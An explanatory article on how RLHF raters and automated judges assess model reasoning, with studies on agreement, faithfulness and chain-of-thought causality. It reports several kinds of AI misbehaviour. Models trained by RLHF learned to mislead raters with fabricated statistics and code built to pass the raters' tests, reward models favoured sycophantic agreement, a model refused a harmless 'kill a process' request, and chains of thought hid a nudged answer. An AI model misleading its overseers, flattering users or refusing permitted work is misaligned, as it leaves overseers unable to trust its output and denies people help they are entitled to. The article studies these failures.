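# Human feedback that separates rote compliance from genuine reasoning in AI models

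## What rote compliance and genuine reasoning mean, and how feedback trains a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers then adjust them with human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, and further training makes outputs of the approved kind more likely. Developers use this method to shape tone, accuracy, and conduct, which includes when to refuse a request or what advice to give someone in a difficult position. In matters of conduct, a model complies by rote when it gives the approved response because the prompt resembles examples from its training, whatever considerations the case contains. It reasons genuinely when it responds to the considerations themselves. Both can lead to the same verdict, and the person giving feedback usually sees only the text.

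Suppose a woman writes that her mother, who is 79 and in the early stages of dementia, keeps getting calls from fraudsters. She asks how to read her mother's messages secretly. One model replies that it cannot help anyone read another person's private messages, that privacy is important, and that she should consult a professional. A second model also declines, but says that her mother can probably still make most decisions for herself, suggests asking her directly, and explains how to block unknown callers. A rater (a person who judges model outputs) would probably prefer the second reply, which is more useful to the daughter. But the rater cannot tell from the text whether the second model weighed the mother's remaining capacity or had learned that refusals score better when they repeat a detail from the prompt and offer an alternative.

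*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes the contrast as one between moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) and moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations). It also describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem": nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays.

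### Three meanings of "genuine reasoning"

People who ask for genuine reasoning from a model may want any of three properties, and a model can have any one of them without the other two.

Argument quality is how good the visible reasoning is as an argument, regardless of who or what produced it. A model might refuse every request about someone else's phone and attach an excellent paragraph on dementia and autonomy to each refusal. The argument quality would be high, but the paragraph would play no part in the decision, because the model would refuse even if the mother had asked her daughter to read the messages. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports something similar in real models. The study sorted their explanations by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, in which the highest stages appeal to general principles. Nearly all the models wrote overwhelmingly at the highest stages,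 and some used such justifications for low-stage choices of action.

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the model's answer. A faithful explanation can still be a poor argument. If the phone-refusing model wrote only that the request mentions another person's messages and that it refuses such requests, the explanation would be thin but accurate, a true report of rote compliance. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They objected that researchers often conflated the two. They gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation to be the model's real grounds. An explanation that is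 convincing but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give that judge.

A model is sensitive to reasons if its response changes when a relevant consideration changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. Its answer should become yes if the mother has asked for help with her messages, but should not change if she is 81 instead of 79. A model could pass both tests and still explain itself badly, for instance by saying only that phones are complicated. Current models often fail tests of this kind. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same dilemmas under four protocols, which varied features such as the position of the instructions and the order of the parts of the response, without adding moral evidence. Verdicts that no one was at fault still flipped 82.8% of the time across the protocols, and even the most stable verdict, that the other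 party was at fault, showed 40.5% disagreement. Models designed to deliberate at length were no more consistent.

A single response can also contain sound reasoning that does not determine its answer. Many models now write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before the final answer. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) classified 500 chains of thought from cases where a model had given in to a misleading nudge, such as an appeal to authority or to majority opinion. On factual questions, an average of 34.8% reached the correct conclusion and then gave the nudged answer anyway. On moral questions, only 16.0% did this. In 81.6%, the reasoning itself incorporated the nudge, so a rater would have no correct intermediate conclusion to compare with the final answer.

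None of the three properties requires conscious understanding, so a developer can investigate them without settling the philosophical question of whether a model has any awareness of the reasons it writes down.

A short, formulaic answer is sometimes the right one. Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour's dog should get a refusal, and adding three paragraphs of deliberation would not improve it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally favour judgement over rules. But they see a place for clear rules where errors are very costly, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Their example of a bad rule is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." They worry that a model taught to follow this rule even when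 it doesn't serve the person would come to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

The problem with rote compliance is easiest to see when a harmless request resembles a harmful one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. The model declined to harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone for such refusals, because the developers' choice of data and the instructions given to the deployed model also contributed.

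### How a rater's choice becomes a model's behaviour

The standard procedure has three steps. Developers first train the model on example responses until it can follow instructions. They then show raters two outputs for the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers ask raters to grade outputs on a scale instead, though they often convert the grades into a record of which output was better.

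The usual reward model assumes that a rater's choice depends on the scores in this way:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. The probability that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. This is about 0.13 when the model scored the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scored it two points lower.

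*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, points out that adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because only the difference between two responses' scores matters. A high score therefore does not guarantee good reasoning. When both responses in a pair are rote, the better-sounding one still wins, and training moves the model towards it.

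A comparison also records very little information. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The rater preferred the longer answer. They may have chosen it for the correct name, the caution, or the fuller sentence, but the dataset's preference label does not show which. The reward model learns whatever features predict the choices across many such pairs, so if preferred answers tend to end with a note of caution, it will reward such notes.

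The reward therefore depends on what the rater sees. The reward model takes in the prompt and the response, and its formula has no term for the process that produced the response. Two models that wrote the same refusal to the daughter, word for word, would receive the same score even if only one of them had responded to her mother's situation. Feedback can still favour sensitivity to reasons indirectly. A model that refuses every request about another person's phone will be wrong whenever the owner has agreed, and raters who see such cases can mark it down. Raters can't distinguish the two models on prompts where blanket refusal and attention to the reasons lead to the same answer, which is why tests that alter one fact in the question are useful.

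Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it stood before this step. Developers include the penalty because the language model may otherwise exploit the reward model's flaws instead of improving. Lambert describes the reward as a proxy and connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Optimisation against a reward model has produced verbose, confident-sounding responses that score well but are no more helpful. If raters favour signs of deliberation, the same process would probably produce more of those signs.

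Replacing the human rater with an automated judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, does not remove this problem. The main attraction of automated judges is price. Lambert estimates that a single preference costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a language model. His rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while model feedback has low noise and high bias. An automated judge biased toward thoughtful-sounding prose would therefore favor it consistently.

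### Marking the answer, marking the steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school mathematics. Outcome supervision required checking only the final number. For process supervision, people read each worked solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that put the right answer out of reach unless the model undid it. The researchers also counted how often a correct final answer rested on at least one wrong step, since checking answers alone would miss those errors. Such cases are like a correct refusal given for bad reasons, and process supervision made them less common.

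Even so, a rater who marks steps sees only the written steps. Marking them can improve the argument, but it doesn't show whether the argument produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness. People who understood a model well enough to check its explanation would not need the explanation, so they actually judge how convincing it is. Better results for users would not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the two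 researchers call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Training a model on raters' preferences among explanations looks very much like that pursuit.

This argument fits explanations written after a decision better than it fits a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can influence it. A chain of thought therefore has a better chance of being faithful, but it can still be unfaithful, as it was in the models that reasoned to one conclusion and answered with another. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more direct kind of test, in which researchers erase the parts of the input that an explanation identifies as important and see whether the decision changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on their work to require checks that could refute an explanation, and follows them in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

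### Whether judges agree, and on what

Using raters to separate rote compliance from reasoning requires knowing how good they are at it. This includes both their reliability (whether they agree with one another) and their validity (whether they measure what they are meant to measure).

Simple percentages exaggerate reliability when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into "reasoned" and "rote", and each calls 90 of them reasoned. They agree on 84 answers, which sounds impressive. But if each had handed out the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

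κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two raters score (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. By a common convention, values below 0.20 count as slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, and 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

High kappa does not establish validity, since two raters could agree perfectly because both reward length. Low kappa may mean that the judges are answering different questions. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared automated methods for judging whether a chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. On one set of 3,232 cases, two of the methods agreed 82.3% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.35. Young traces the disagreements to what each method counted, since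 some counted a mention of the hint and a stricter one checked whether the answer depended on it.

A judge also needs a low false positive rate, the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are sound and 100 are rote, and a judge catches 80 of the rote ones but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 170 answers, 90 of which are sound. If the judge tends to mistake brevity for rote compliance, many of those 90 will be short, correct replies to clear-cut requests, and training on its verdicts would teach the model to pad such replies.

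## Raters who choose between whole answers

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example of a model trained on choices between whole answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Pairs of contractors agreed on the better output 72.6% of the time. Pairs from a second group, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

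If either output in a pair was equally likely to win, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The 72.6% rate would then correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45, which is moderate, although Ouyang and colleagues called the agreement rates "quite high". Their reward model predicted raters' choices about as well as another contractor would have. It matched 72.4% of the choices made by the raters it had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other raters.

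Later agreement figures vary widely. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, human raters agreed nearly 80% of the time in a check of 300 pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two widely used datasets and found much less agreement. Kappa, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judge every pair. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time.

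Raters are also inconsistent with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some disagreement between raters comes from very weak preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that some choices express a stable preference, some express a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, and some express no preference at all.

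### Why the choices differ

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read a sample of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and a vague prompt that the two answers had interpreted differently in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, a fifth of the disputes involved two refusals, with raters divided over how the model should decline. A rater would face that kind of choice with the two replies to the daughter who wanted to read her mother's messages. Even the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

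Similar quality between the two answers seems to explain less of the disagreement between experts and crowdworkers than one might expect. Jha grouped the MultiPref pairs by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. The expert and crowd majorities differed on about half the pairs in every group, including the one with the widest gap, though a model's overall quality is only a rough guide to the quality of any particular answer. On the easier pairs, where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

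Some disagreement is error, and better instructions can reduce it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates this kind from disagreement on subjective tasks, where people have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from mental health, where experts rated safety differently because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores would not settle which philosophy was right. Raters asked whether a model reasoned well about a moral problem would probably disagree in the same way.

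Standard reward models lose information about disagreement between raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that these models favored one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every dissenting vote.

Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave three trained raters a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and asked only whether the model's answer matched the reference fully, partly or not at all. The average kappa between two raters was 0.80. The raters had also passed a 350-task trial, so their training may partly explain the high agreement. But raters have no reference answer to compare against when they judge whether a model responded to the reasons in a case.

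### Raters misled by a trained model

A model in training can learn to produce the answers that raters wrongly approve. Disagreement between raters would matter less if their mistakes were random, because a large enough dataset would average them out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to exploit raters' mistakes by comparing how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

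In the reading comprehension task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and raters earned more for correct decisions. They judged one answer at a time, but one of the two reward models for the reading task was trained on choices between whole answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models. The other was trained on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question. For programming, the reward was based on whether a program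 passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the checks raters ran themselves.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

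Training barely improved the models' correctness, but raters approved their answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. After training, raters in the first reading condition were less accurate than chance. Wen and colleagues call the last column the false positive rate because they count an accepted answer as a "positive", but these errors would be called misses for a judge whose job is to flag bad answers.

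The raters put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented better evidence. For one question, about the economics of open-access journals, it made up statistics, and a rater commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

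A later replication attempt casts doubt on how typical this training was. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training got only the opening of each passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate about 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. When the replicators reran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

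The replicators then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas the original setup had produced no gain. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since real raters can't check long documents either. The replicators countered that the paper never mentioned this.

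The replication covered only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human study, so the measurements of the raters still stand. People with the passage in front of them accepted most of the wrong answers that a persuasive model defended. But the study no longer supports an estimate of how often ordinary training produces such a model. The flaw also matters for raters asked to reward genuine reasoning, who would be in much the same position as those reward models because they would see only the argument.

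### Agreeable answers

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped. Each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points.

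Researchers wrote three kinds of reply to 266 common misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The preference model (a reward model) behind Anthropic's Claude 2 chose the agreeable reply over the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeable reply, but chose the agreeable reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Both corrections were true, so one did better than the other because of how it was written and what it explained.

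But agreement is often the right response, so counting all of it as flattery exaggerates the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated judge to check whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

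Moral questions were a troubling exception in Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference rose to 23.4 points there, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so someone who has just described a quarrel may be choosing between two judgments of their own behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rater's role and instructions help explain such differences between datasets.

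Automated judges can also lead models to agree when they shouldn't. In a small training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Models trained under these instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained under instructions that downplayed those values.

A rater's choice between whole answers reflects a mixture of correctness, length, tone, agreement with the user and the appearance of thought. More raters would give a more precise measure of this mixture but would not separate its parts. Wen and colleagues suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit, but they did not test this.

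### Time, expertise and assistance

These raters may have been rushed, underqualified or poorly equipped, but the evidence on time is indirect because none of these studies varied the time limit alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code, yet caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs, so more time would solve only part of the problem.

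Expertise alone does not guarantee agreement either, as the MultiPref experts and the mental health specialists showed. Combining several raters' judgments improves accuracy modestly. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote 80.6%.

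AI assistance can help human raters. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with a critic model wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone. In the study by Jain and colleagues, an AI checker reached 87.7% accuracy. Having human raters judge the sentences where its confidence was lowest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those raters the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

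When raters also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to make them worse. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar weakness among experts who used an automated judge to rate teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the judge's output, and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct judgements.

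These gains came on tasks where someone could check whether an answer was right. Search results can show that a sentence is false, and running a program can expose a bug. A rater couldn't use either method to find out whether the model would have refused the daughter no matter what she said about her mother.

Automated judges label more consistently than human raters in some respects. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. But Jha found that three automated judges agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judges also reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

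Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to improve automated raters by supplying the reasons that human ratings leave out. They gave a reasoning model the human raters' guidelines and an item to score, such as a short story or a chatbot's reply. The model wrote sixteen chains of thought, each ending in a score, and the researchers kept the first whose score matched the human one. They then trained a smaller model on this reasoning. Its average agreement with human ratings across eight tasks rose from 0.197 to 0.281, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Training on the scores alone gave 0.191, so the gain came from the inferred reasoning. For larger models that they could not retrain, the researchers used the same reasoning to write clearer guidelines, which raised agreement from 0.316 to 0.361.

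The method failed badly on one of the most subjective tasks, judging how engaging a story was. Agreement on that task fell from 0.275 to 0.048 after training. The method also can't show why the human raters gave their scores, because the filter keeps a chain of thought if it reaches the same score as the person, and two judges can reach the same score for different reasons.

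## Readers asked which reasoning step mattered

A chain of thought gives a rater more information than a bare answer. If raters could identify which of its sentences shaped the later ones, they might be able to tell whether a model had used the considerations it wrote down or only recited them. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this. They consider this ability necessary for reading a chain of thought as a faithful explanation, because a reader who is wrong about how the steps depend on one another may also be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

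### How the researchers found the dependencies

The researchers started with chains of thought that models had already written and split them into sentences. To find out whether a later "target" sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, left everything else before the target in place, and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence:

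s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, S) ≉ M(q, S without s_c)

Here s_c is the earlier sentence, s_t is the target, q is the problem, and S is all the sentences before the target. M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a regenerated sentence could differ by chance. The researchers prevented this by making the model take the most probable option every time, on the same hardware. They did not test the sentence immediately before the target, because a model whose latest sentence is removed just writes it again. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out those in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the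 ratings.

### The test and its results

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, each solved the same 15 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, producing 30 chains of thought. The researchers made 50 multiple-choice questions from these. Each question showed the problem and the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote in place of the target after that deletion.

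The researchers preregistered the design and analysis. They recruited 80 people online, all with English as a first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and paid extra for high scores. Individual participants chose the right sentence between 12% and 48% of the time. The average was 29.0%, when guessing would give 25%. Across 80 people, that difference is too large to be luck, but it amounts to about two more correct answers out of 50.

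Pooling the votes helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, which would almost never happen if they were guessing. That sentence was the right one only 40% of the time, according to the introduction and results section. The abstract gives 42%, which can't be correct for 25 questions, since ten right answers make 40% and eleven make 44%. Because there were only 25 questions, a result of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

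Education and experience made no detectable difference to accuracy. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and the others 30%. Those with a master's degree scored 29%, and those with a bachelor's 28%. Frequent users of AI did no better than occasional ones, and people who already knew about reasoning texts did no better than those who didn't. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, and answers that took longer were not more accurate. Everyone had a degree, so the results can't show whether education matters across a wider range of education levels. The study also did not recruit researchers who work on the inner workings of models.

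Only the model that had written the text affected participants' scores, which were 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score was below chance, which suggests that participants tended to pick particular wrong sentences in its reasoning.

### "Let me break this down step by step"

Levy and colleagues illustrate the test with a problem that asks how many metres James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. After six sentences of preamble, the model writes the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates are an opening remark that James is doing sprints, a restatement of the whole problem, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and "First, let's understand the components here."

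The answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". With that sentence deleted, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find", so it seems to have started planning a calculation instead of listing another fact. A reader looking for the source of the 60 metres would probably choose the restatement, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem itself. The test therefore measures dependence on a sentence rather than on the information in it. It also doesn't measure whether the final answer, 540 metres, would have changed.

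The results on other questions are harder to explain. In one about discounted glasses, the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?", depended on "Okay, let's see", at the start of the reasoning. When the researchers deleted that opening, the model skipped the check and moved on to the total cost. Most participants traced the target to the calculation of the discounted price instead, and it's hard to see how anyone could have found the right answer by reading. Participants did much better when the dependence followed the arithmetic. Most correctly traced "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" to "Let me calculate 25% of 16."

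### How much the deletion test can establish

One objection is that a deletion may change only what the model happens to write next. The test does not count simple rewording, because the similarity rating was about meaning and the sentence's role in the solution, but it does count a change in the order of the same steps. Also, because the model always takes the most probable word, a trivial deletion can switch it between two almost equally likely continuations, and the test records this as a dependence just as strong as any other. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is not enough to establish causes, and that researchers should regenerate the text many times and compare the range of outcomes.

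Even so, the sentence's influence in the sprint example may be more than a quirk of the method. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took the reasoning for ten difficult mathematics problems and regenerated it 100 times from each sentence. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. "Let me break this down" is a planning sentence, and a reader looking for facts could easily skip it.

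Repetition can cause the opposite error by hiding a real dependence. In a question about sheep, most participants thought that the calculation of Charleston's flock depended on an earlier statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The calculation does use that fact, but deleting the statement had no effect because the problem also states the fact and the model repeats it just before the calculation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or deleting single steps revealed little about their importance, and attributes this to the same kind of redundancy. Macar and colleagues dealt with the redundancy by regenerating the text repeatedly until a deleted idea stopped reappearing. Planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

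Repetition can't explain all of the readers' errors, though. In the sheep question, the correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep". Deleting that sentence changed the target, even though the problem and an earlier sentence also state it.

The answer key also depends on how researchers measure influence. Bogdan and colleagues compared their regeneration method with one that blocks the model's attention to a sentence and records how later sentences shift. The two methods' rankings of sentence pairs had an average correlation of 0.20, which the researchers consider substantial because the methods capture partly different kinds of influence. But answer keys based on the two methods would often differ, and some of the readers' "wrong" answers might be right under a different measure.

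The problems were also easy, and models may have little need for their written steps on such problems. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step, removed the rest of the chain of thought and made the model continue. On GSM8K, Google's Gemma-2-9B silently ignored the error 94.5% of the time and reached a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the figure was 40.9%. If DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 behaved similarly, participants were looking for steps that affected the answer in texts where the content of the steps had very little effect. They might do better on harder problems, where the content of a step matters more.

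Editing the text can also exaggerate a step's importance. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models artificial lookup puzzles and replaced the internal activity at one written step with activity from a run where that step named something else. In Qwen3-4B, this changed the final answer as predicted 76.9% of the time. Editing the words instead changed it 88.2% of the time, and the gap was widest on the easiest puzzles. Most of the written steps mattered on either measure, so the readers' low scores are not evidence that chains of thought have no effect on the answer.

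Levy and colleagues conclude more broadly from their result that reasoning models use language effectively but in a way that is foreign to people. Their follow-up, *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), compares a model to someone whose memory is wiped every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. The person can add one word at a time and needs the writing to continue. But the writing may leave out most of the calculation, or use a private code that an observer would misread. Likewise, a chain of thought could be necessary for a model's answer without explaining it.

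The reading test alone does not show that models differ from people in this way, because it included no reasoning written by people. A person thinking aloud might also check their work because of an earlier "okay, let's see", and readers might miss that just as often.

### Agreement between readers

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but a related study also found a gap between what readers see in a text and what a causal measure detects. In *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), four of the researchers marked how the steps in 31 chains of thought were connected, for instance as premise and result. Pairs of annotators working separately reached an agreement of 0.92 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The researchers then tried to predict these connections with a causal measure, the attention-blocking method. On competition mathematics, it did little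 better than assuming each step was connected to the steps nearest it.

These annotators had helped design the categories, which probably explains some of their agreement. Untrained readers agree much less. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people which step led most directly to the final answer, and agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on how the reasoning was laid out. The researchers measured agreement because they thought correctness was too hard to define for this question.

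Some researchers use readers' judgements as their standard, though even readers who agree may be wrong about the model's process. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs its labellers to read a chain of thought and decide whether it truthfully represents the model's reasoning. In *SpatialChain* (2026), six annotators rated answers to questions about images. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.673 for the correctness of the answer and 0.443 for the faithfulness of the reasoning. The paper treats agreement between people as the ceiling for any rater, and reports that its automated judge reaches it. But if people share a mistaken reading, a judge that matches them will make the same mistake. *C2-Faith* (2026) instead tests automated judges on reasoning with planted faults, so the right answer doesn't depend on human opinion.

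### Judging the argument instead

Raters who assess argument quality only need to decide whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. The reader who connects the restated problem to the 60 metres judges this correctly. Similarly, a rater can judge whether the mother's remaining capacity is a good reason for the daughter to ask her directly before reading her messages. The results from school mathematics give no reason to distrust that judgement, but they do give reason to doubt a rater's further claim that the model declined because of the mother's capacity.

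People can be good at finding faults in the text itself. Lim and colleagues planted errors in otherwise correct reasoning, and participants who read an ordinary chain of thought identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time. They wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound examples. Both figures are rough because each is based on fewer than 50 judgements. More participants said they preferred a format that sets out a plan before carrying it out, but with it they found only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported one in 19.2% of the sound examples. Raters' preference for well-organised reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how well they can check it.

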